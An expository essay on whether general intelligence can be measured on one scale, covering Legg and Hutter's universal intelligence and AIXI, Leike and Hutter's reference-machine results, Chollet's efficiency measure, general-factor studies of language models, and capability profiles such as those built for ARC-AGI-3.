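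Whether a system's parts share what they learn matters more than whether the system masters every task itself. A person who hears that a bridge has closed can change her route to work, postpone a delivery and warn a friend who is about to cross it. In a group of specialist programs, the traffic program might have a record of the closure while the delivery program keeps sending lorries to the bridge. The group could have every skill the person has and still handle the closure worse than she does.

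## Can general intelligences be ranked on a single scale?

A person may handle a closed bridge better than a group of specialist programs, while the programs translate contracts better. Deciding which is more intelligent overall requires combining many such comparisons into one score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) attempts this. It condenses dozens of existing definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turns that definition into a formula.

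### Adding up every computable environment

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

The letter π stands for the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far, and μ stands for an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 of them will land heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. With fair coins, the agent should always guess 1, which wins half the time, but a more intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

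Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for dogs, flies and chatbots alike. Since a fly can't understand instructions, the agent gets rewards instead and has to work out the goal from them, as a dog does from treats.

V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to get in that environment. No environment may give more than 1 in total, so V is always between 0 and 1. Without some such limit, Legg and Hutter would have had to choose how much early rewards count compared with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per turn, while another gets 0.2 per turn for 80 turns as it explores, and 1 per turn after that. After 100 turns, the quick one leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 turns, the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. With the limit, the weighting depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time, which can be early or late.

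K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Σ adds up each V times its weight for every computable environment, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

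There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests already reward this preference in questions where people continue a series of numbers.

A complex environment isn't necessarily hard. An environment with thousands of intricate rules is easy if the agent gets the full reward whatever it does.

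The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records how much reward each action has brought, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. It would still fail in an environment that rewards it only for alternating between "up" and "down", because it ignores its own last action. A version that remembers two steps back would succeed there and should score higher still. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the senses.

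### AIXI

AIXI, an agent Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It extends Solomonoff's ideal predictor from prediction to action. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring in each environment, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

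No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because both depend on K. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Suppose it has found a description 50 bits long, and a 40-bit program is still running after a year. Because of the halting problem, the computer may be unable to tell whether that program will ever finish. So it can find shorter descriptions but can't always confirm that it has the shortest. Even with the right value of K for every environment, working through all of AIXI's possible futures would take far too long.

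Legg and Hutter suggest that a practical test could use a random sample of environments and replace K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. One such measure, devised by Leonid Levin, is computable, and the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo had already used it to grade puzzles like those in IQ tests. On his scale, continuing the letters a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9. People have taken his test, with plausible results. But his puzzles only test prediction, whereas Υ also covers environments that respond to what the agent does. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on a test closer to the original definition and acknowledged that building one isn't straightforward.

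Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. They think it is better to define the ideal and accept that tests only approximate it. This is a fair reply to the complaint that nobody can compute Υ, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the weights, because they affect what the ideal is.

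### What happens when the weights change

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.3875 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4625 | 0.5625 |

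With the original weights, A's score is 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625, and B's is 0.4625. If environment 2 is the simplest instead, the first two weights swap and B leads 0.5625 to 0.3875, although neither agent has changed. A is ahead whenever environment 1 has more than 1.2 times the weight of environment 2.

K measures the lengths of programs run on an idealised computer called the *reference machine*, and the choice of machine affects which environment is simplest. Choosing the machine is like choosing the programming language for Solomonoff's predictor, and someone could invent a language that makes chess very simple by representing it with the single symbol "c".

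Switching reference machines changes every complexity by at most the length of a translator that lets one machine run programs written for the other. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters for many purposes, such as measuring a program a million bits long, but it can change a weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter recognised that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

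Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. One of its proofs begins with an AIXI that uses some ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that gives no reward forever after the first action this AIXI takes, and the maximum reward forever after any other. They then choose a new reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it has, say, 99 per cent of the total weight. Measured with the new machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any program that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

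Leike and Hutter also show that a bad reference machine can ruin AIXI's own behaviour. Suppose AIXI starts with a probability of 10/11 that it will get nothing, forever, if it ever breaks some rule, such as "do nothing", and gives the remaining 1/11 to an ordinary mixture of environments. Breaking the rule then has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will obey as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying, so it never learns that the threat is false. They compare this to a fear of hell that keeps someone faithful to a dogma. If the rule predicts every third symbol of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, less often than someone tossing a coin.

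The voting learner described earlier could recover from bad starting weights because it saw each day's weather regardless of what it had predicted. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts researchers' conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but with bad enough starting weights it never does.

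For any program that a computer can run, there is also a reference machine on which that program scores almost as high as any agent could, even if the program does nothing.

These reference machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. Their theorems show that nothing in the formula prevents two ordinary programming languages from ranking real systems very differently, though they don't show that this would happen. Someone who wants an absolute scale therefore needs an independent reason for choosing one reference machine over the others.

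### Can the measure be repaired?

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to remedy this by finding a natural reference machine. He looked at how easily different machines can imitate one another, hoping to derive a stable set of probabilities that would show which were simplest, but found that no such set exists.

Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also might not exclude the bad machines. By their calculations, the translator for a dogmatic machine has to contain the rule the machine enforces, but "do nothing" is a very short rule. For the translator in the opposite direction, a threshold of 0.1 like the one above adds only about four bits.

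Several researchers have tried to fix AIXI by making it explore more. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. This can reveal that a threat is empty, but some threats are real, and an agent that tests them all may do itself permanent harm. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that is guaranteed to do well eventually, in a technical sense, and point out that it must sometimes take actions that are probably disastrous by its own estimates. It could also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, since no agent could do better from there. Exploration improves the agent but doesn't change the measure, so the scores of A and B in the table would still depend on the weights.

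A more radical response is to give up the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with relating intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter want to reward good judgement rather than luck. In one of their examples, a stranger gives a player $10 each time he says "yes", then shoots anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying "no", but that doesn't make him intelligent. Legg and Hutter are right about this game, but a reason to *expect* the world to be simple isn't obviously a reason to count success in simple worlds as more intelligent. Most people would be more impressed by someone who could cope with a complicated world.

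### Skill for a given amount of practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives up on an absolute scale and measures intelligence relative to a stated scope. He also thinks that measuring skill alone is a mistake, because developers can raise it as far as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

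Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out some details, each task contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The score is the average over all the tasks in the scope. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it gets from practice. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the solution the system still has to work out, beyond its starting knowledge and the simplest program that would have handled the practice examples perfectly. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

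Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, so their priors are 0.2, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. The quick learner needs 400 bits of experience, while the slow learner needs 1,000 because it keeps missing things and has to see them again. The quick learner's efficiency is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 2/3, and the slow learner's is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0), or 1/3. The quick learner therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally skilled.

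A machine that could already do the task would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to work out. The contractor from the first section, which outperforms people at most paid work but never learns, would therefore score very low on Chollet's measure. That seems odd if we want to know what a machine can do for us, but Chollet is trying to measure how efficiently it learns. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that this is all people mean by the word.

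Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about how much efficiency matters. Their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data, since slow learners miss out on rewards. But they exclude computing resources, and say that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing resources, though he suggests that others could add computation, time, energy or risk. Each addition could produce a different ranking, as counting hours instead of games did for AlphaZero.

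### Why Chollet compares machines with humans

Chollet believes that every measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that the value of one scope over another is subjective. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups, so it makes sense to talk about general fitness. But general fitness also has a limited scope, since even the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus.

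Human thinking is likewise broad but limited. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the *longest* route, people did worse than a simple rule that always adds the farthest point. People can also pack shapes together in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but not in four. Chollet concludes that the brain has no universal intelligence for AI to copy, and that for now researchers can meaningfully assess intelligence only on human tasks.

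Chollet has a more practical reason for taking human priors as the reference. His formula could in principle compare systems that start with different knowledge, but nobody can measure in bits everything that a person or a machine knows at the start. A fair comparison is easier with tasks that require only knowledge both have. To identify that knowledge, Chollet relies on a theory in developmental psychology about what humans are born with. It includes a sense of small numbers and basic geometry, and the expectations that objects hold together and don't vanish and that some things act towards goals. He designed his ARC puzzles to require only this knowledge. In each puzzle, the test-taker works out a rule from a few coloured grids.

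This is a sensible way to compare machines with humans, but a poor way to compare machines with one another if they start with very different knowledge. Chollet accepts that a system with fewer priors than a human is at a disadvantage on such a test, and that one with more shouldn't take it. Language models complicate this further because they learn from billions of pages of text. The formula counts that knowledge against a model whether it is treated as priors or as experience, but a score on a set of puzzles doesn't measure how much of it the model used.

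The formula also uses the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so no one can compute it exactly, and the result depends somewhat on the programming language. Chollet is open about the largest choice, the value of each task. He says that someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. He therefore offers many scales, one for each choice of scope and values.

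### Is any set of weights better than the others?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this problem has no solution. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Reducing that to one number would require sorting all tasks into types, deciding how much each type matters, measuring performance on each, and combining the results. One method might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible method would give a very different score.

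Even the way tasks are sorted into types can decide which machine ranks higher. Suppose machine P scores 0.9 at arithmetic and 0.3 at conversation, while machine Q scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the two types have equal weight, P leads by 0.6 to 0.55. But someone might reasonably divide conversation into three types: giving advice, telling stories and making jokes. If each machine's conversation score applies to all three, and the four types have equal weight, Q leads by 0.675 to 0.45.

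Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using human tasks as the standard. They ask why apes shouldn't be the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too. Almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and by a dolphin's standard, people could fall short because they can't communicate by echolocation. They think any attempt to remove this bias by weighting all possible tasks fairly will either fail or produce many different, equally arbitrary composites.

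Leike and Hutter's theorems support them on this. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid favouring any culture or species by basing their measure on computation, but the choice of reference machine can favour anything. The argument is weaker against Chollet, who never claimed that his choice of scope was neutral.

The weights would matter much less if a system that was good at one thing were usually good at everything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this holds for machines, and point out that IQ tests at best track a broader set of abilities in one species. Whether AI systems' test scores correlate as human scores do is an empirical question, and their argument about weights is strongest if the correlations are weak.

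### Rankings that don't need a perfect scale

Some rankings need no weights. If we add an agent C to the earlier table, with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, both A and B do better than C in every environment, so C comes last whatever positive weights we choose. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a *partial order*, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others, such as A and B, unranked. Similarly, if a new version of a program does every task on a list at least as well as the old version, and at least one task better, it is more capable at those tasks, and we can say so without deciding how much each task matters.

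A partial order becomes less useful as the list of environments grows. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent ranks above another. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice forever and gives the other agent nothing. No agent therefore ranks above even one that acts at random. Anyone who takes general intelligence to cover every computable environment cannot rank agents without weighting the environments.

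It also can't rank a person above a chess program, because the program is better at chess. Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They are surely right, and this limits how far their argument goes. A leads B whenever environment 1 has more than 1.2 times the weight of environment 2, so people who disagree about whether it should have twice the weight or ten times can still agree that A is ahead. Similarly, only someone who gave chess an absurdly large weight would rank the chess program above a person. A ranking is secure if every set of weights that anyone would seriously defend produces it, even if no single set is the correct one.

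In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the most advanced AI was far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Claims that machines are above or below humans overall become harder to defend as machines acquire the mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence.

When reasonable weightings rank machines differently, the intended use can sometimes determine which weighting to apply. Suppose a clinic spends 70 per cent of its office hours writing up notes, 20 per cent booking appointments and 10 per cent translating leaflets. Machine A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on these tasks, and machine B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Weighted by the clinic's hours, A leads by 0.75 to 0.69. For a refugee charity that spends 10 per cent of its time on notes, 20 per cent on bookings and 70 per cent on translation, B leads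 by 0.87 to 0.33. Neither set of weights is arbitrary, because each reflects how the organisation spends its time. Governments measure inflation in much the same way, weighting prices by what households spend, and the result is useful even though a pensioner and a student may face different rates.

Some purposes can also be a reason not to add up scores at all. In unsupervised work where any serious failure would be a disaster, a system's lowest score may matter most. By that standard B beats A, even with the weights that put A ahead, because B's lowest score is 0.4 and A's is 0.2.

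Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly conclude that general intelligence is relative to the goals and environments of interest. They argue against a scale that would suit every purpose, which doesn't rule out the clinic's scale. But the clinic would be wrong to say that its scale shows which machine is more intelligent in general.

Forecasts often assume a scale that suits every purpose. If machines overtake the average person at translation ten years before they do at cooking, someone who cares mostly about translation will date human-level AI a decade earlier than someone who cares mostly about cooking will. A prediction that machine intelligence will double every year requires a ranking and also units in which one intelligence can be twice another. A forecaster can avoid both problems by specifying the quantity that will grow, such as the share of jobs on a published list that machines can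 do without help.

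## Do the abilities of today's AI systems rise and fall together?

How much the choice of weights matters depends partly on whether abilities rise and fall together, as people's tend to. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently started to look for it in AI models.

### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. People with better verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better memories and solve spatial puzzles better. Statisticians measure this link with a *correlation*, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no tendency to do so, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Ilić and Gignac (2023),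 in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between tests of human ability at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Because the correlations are positive, one number per person can summarise much of a long list of scores. That number estimates the *general factor*, or *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores. By comparison, a single factor could account for no more than about 10 per cent of the variation across ten unrelated tests, and would account for all of it if the tests were perfectly correlated.

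Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the general factor predicts people's job performance, education and health, and that independently designed sets of tests yield almost the same factor. But he separates this statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Spearman believed in such a capacity and called it "mental energy".

The regularity could exist without the capacity. Suppose people have nine unrelated skills, and three tests each draw equally on six of them:

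| | Skills 1–3 | Skills 4–6 | Skills 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test C | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose three tests each draw equally on six of nine unrelated skills, and any two tests share three of those skills. The correlation between any two tests is then 3/6, or 0.5, which is about the average correlation between tests taken by people. A single factor accounts for two thirds of the variation in scores, even though no skill contributes to all three tests. Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation along these lines in 1916. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities correlate because they help one another develop. A child who reads more, for instance, learns more words and then finds reading easier.

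The psychologist Howard Gardner objected in 1983 that a single score hides separate abilities. His theory of multiple intelligences includes linguistic, logical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, and the ability to understand other people and oneself. Part of his evidence was that brain damage can destroy one ability, such as speech, while leaving others largely intact.

Critics usually reply that several of the abilities Gardner separates, such as the linguistic, logical and spatial ones, are clearly correlated across the population. Brain damage can impair one ability and spare another, but that doesn't show that the abilities vary independently in healthy people. Gardner's case is stronger for music and movement, which most intelligence tests leave out. Accepting *g* is also compatible with recognising separate abilities. In the hierarchy that the psychologist John Carroll drew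 from a survey of studies of mental abilities, *g* is at the top, with broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it and narrower ones below those.

### Looking for a general factor in AI models

To look for a general factor in machines, researchers treat AI models as the people and *benchmarks*, or standard sets of questions, as the tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) did this with 29 language models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than in people, but three factors described the scores better than one. Together the three accounted for 82 per cent of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting text.

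Training affected the three factors differently. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to do better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that helps one ability may harm another. With only 29 models, though, the statistical fit was poor.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores. They expected four narrower abilities beneath it, as in people, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

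More recent studies have also found a dominant factor. Krakauer analysed 19 models with scores on the same five well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 that included tests of paid professional work.

| Source | Systems | Tests | Average correlation | Variation one factor accounts for |
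|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human studies | People | Various | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | – | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers calculated them in slightly different ways. Zhu's 96 systems also include the same model at several settings for how long it reasons, so they aren't 96 independent cases. Even so, AI models' scores are clearly more correlated than people's.

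Benchmark scores have some structure besides the general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses scores on the 39 benchmarks in the organisation's index of AI capability. The largest component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. A much smaller second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at tasks such as operating a computer, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the post calls it "Claudiness".

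In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared six possible structures using the individual answers of more than 4,000 models. They favoured one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models usually did better, but gains from size on one benchmark could come with losses on another.

Zhu tested whether the extra structure helps prediction by hiding one benchmark, summarising each model's scores on the other eleven, and using the summary to predict the hidden score. With the simple statistical methods that predicted best, a summary of three numbers gave slightly better predictions than a single number, but with another family of methods the single number did better. The tests of professional work didn't form a factor of their own, so a model's scores on them mostly followed its scores on the other tests.

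### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. He grouped models by release date and looked at their scores on four benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. This fell to 80 per cent for models released in the next six months and to 64 per cent for those released after that, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering.

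The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. If four models took four unrelated tests, one factor would usually account for more than half the variation by chance alone. The drop to 80 per cent comes from seven models, which is also a small sample.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The calculation produces negative correlations almost automatically, so they are little evidence that models give up one ability for another. If we subtract a student's average mark from each of her marks, some of the results have to be negative, even if she never neglected one subject for another. With five tests that contribute about equally to the general factor, as these do, the average remaining correlation has to be close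 to −1/4.

Models that did better at competition mathematics still tended to do better on PhD-level science questions, and those that did better at school arithmetic still tended to do better at writing short programs. This suggests at least two clusters of skill, although 19 models are too few to be confident about them.

### Why might the scores rise together?

Age is an obvious explanation for why abilities correlate. If a school tested all its pupils, from age five to fifteen, on spelling and running, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation might vanish. AI models have improved so fast that an old model is worse than a new one at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to correlate more strongly for this reason. One such benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019)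 to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

Researchers can adjust for this by comparing each model's score with the score they would expect from its release date. When Krakauer did so, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu found that the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 percentage points, and reported the 14.9-point fall as a failed prediction. So release date explains a good part of the general factor, but not most of it.

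A model's size is closely related to its age. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated 0.54 with the general factor, and most of the benefit came from the first 10 billion parameters.

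But the general factor can be real even if size drives it. If making a network larger improves its law, chemistry and arithmetic all at once, then those abilities have something in common, and adjusting for size removes it. Similarly, Zhu points out that the trend over time contains real progress. We can adjust for size or date to find out what else the models share, but that is a different question from whether their abilities rise together.

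Companies also train their models on much the same text from the internet. Models that had learned more of this text than others would do better on every subject it covers, whether or not learning one subject helps with another, so scores on different subjects would be correlated. Shared text alone couldn't produce this correlation, because models that had learned exactly the same things would all get the same scores.

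The correlations also depend on the choice of benchmarks, because tests that measure nearly the same thing will correlate strongly. In Ilić and Gignac's data, three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were almost the same test. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac think this may have inflated the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the strength of its factor partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

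Overlap between benchmarks can't fully explain why their scores are correlated, though. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into categories such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. The typical correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. If the general factor came mainly from testing the same subject repeatedly, the correlation across categories should be much lower.

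The choice of models also affects how strong the correlations are. Almost all these studies cover general-purpose language models. Stockfish, a chess program, would come first in chess and last in every other subject, and adding a few hundred programs like it would greatly weaken the correlations. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index even if they are very capable in their own field. So the general factor describes the systems that companies chose to build and researchers chose to test, and doesn't show that broad ability is the only kind a machine could have.

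Finally, companies know which benchmarks people watch. A company that prepares its models for all the famous tests will raise those scores together, without necessarily making the models better at other tasks. Some models were trained on the test questions and can answer from memory. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores.

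Epoch AI's post on Claudiness contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and companies can afford to provide them. Either world would produce a general factor. In the contingent world, abilities would be correlated in the same way that the quality of laboratories and sports fields may be correlated across schools. Rich schools can afford better versions of both, although improving one doesn't improve the other.

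The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on making Claude good at coding and similar practical work, and this didn't also make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell, Hao and colleagues' result on instruction training also supports the contingent world. But early language models got better at many language tasks just by learning to predict ordinary text, and they overtook systems designed for those tasks. The truth is probably a mixture, with more transfer between some abilities than others.

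To find out how much of the improvement is deep and how much is contingent, researchers could train several copies of one model, each on a different subject, and then test every copy on all subjects. This would be more useful than collecting more correlations between finished models, which can't separate the two. The answer matters for forecasts. If most of the improvement is deep, models will also get better at tasks nobody has trained them for. If most of it is contingent, they will improve broadly only while companies keep paying for each improvement.

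### Rising together without being level

A strong general factor can seem to conflict with the common observation that AI models are brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. An invented example shows why it doesn't:

| | General knowledge | Mathematics | Remembering last week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 2 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 3 |
| Typical adult | 60 | 50 | 90 |

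Among the three models, every correlation is exactly 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variation, because B scores halfway between A and C on every test. This is true even though the last column barely rises. A correlation measures whether the models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, not how high the scores are. The correlations can therefore be perfect even though model C knows far more than the typical adult and remembers almost nothing from last week.

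The general factor also depends on who takes the tests. Including the adult changes the correlation between knowledge and memory from 1 to about −0.27. A factor that summarises the differences between machines very well can therefore be useless for comparing machines with people.

If all three models had scored 0 on memory, the memory test would not have correlated with any other test, and researchers would have had to drop it. Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that every system shares equally. To find one, researchers have to compare the scores with an outside standard, such as human performance.

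### Capability profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on Carroll's hierarchy and underlies many modern intelligence tests. The paper scores ten broad abilities, leaving out physical skills, at up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

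| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

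GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and lower on none, so in one sense the abilities rose together. But reasoning rose by seven points and general knowledge by only one, and neither model could store new long-term memories. This capability profile, the pattern of a system's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task, is very uneven. Both models scored zero on the tests of long-term memory storage, so those tests can't show how the two differ.

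The total is less informative than the profile. It gives every ability the same weight, which is one of many defensible choices. A system could get 90 points while remembering nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't call it AGI, since they require 100, but someone who saw only the total might think that little was missing. The rise from 27 to 57 also doesn't show that AGI is another three years away, because the remaining points may be much harder to earn.

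The list of abilities may also be incomplete, because it comes mainly from research into how people's test scores *differ*. Something nearly everyone can do equally well, such as recognising their own kitchen, won't stand out in that research, however much intelligence it takes. Hendrycks and colleagues partly correct for this by including many tasks that most people find easy. But a machine might still lack some ability that psychologists never had reason to measure.

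In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a stricter way to build such profiles. Their ten faculties overlap with those of Hendrycks and colleagues but also include attention, social understanding and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They propose several kinds of test for each faculty, private questions that models can't have seen, and an independent organisation to check the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The profile would show what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

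Burnell and colleagues do not add a system's results across faculties into one total. They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. So far they have published only profiles of imaginary systems. They think existing tests do not adequately cover several of the faculties, including learning, attention and social understanding, and are developing new ones with other researchers.

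Most adults wouldn't beat the median adult on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the chance of doing so would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance is higher because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, about 1 adult in 11 would succeed. The other ten would each fall below the median on at least one faculty, and many of them manage perfectly well because they can choose work that suits them or ask for help.

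### One model, two scores

Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. They accept that the same model can therefore appear more or less intelligent depending on its *harness*, the software that connects it to a task. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how large this effect can be.

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, puts the test-taker in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

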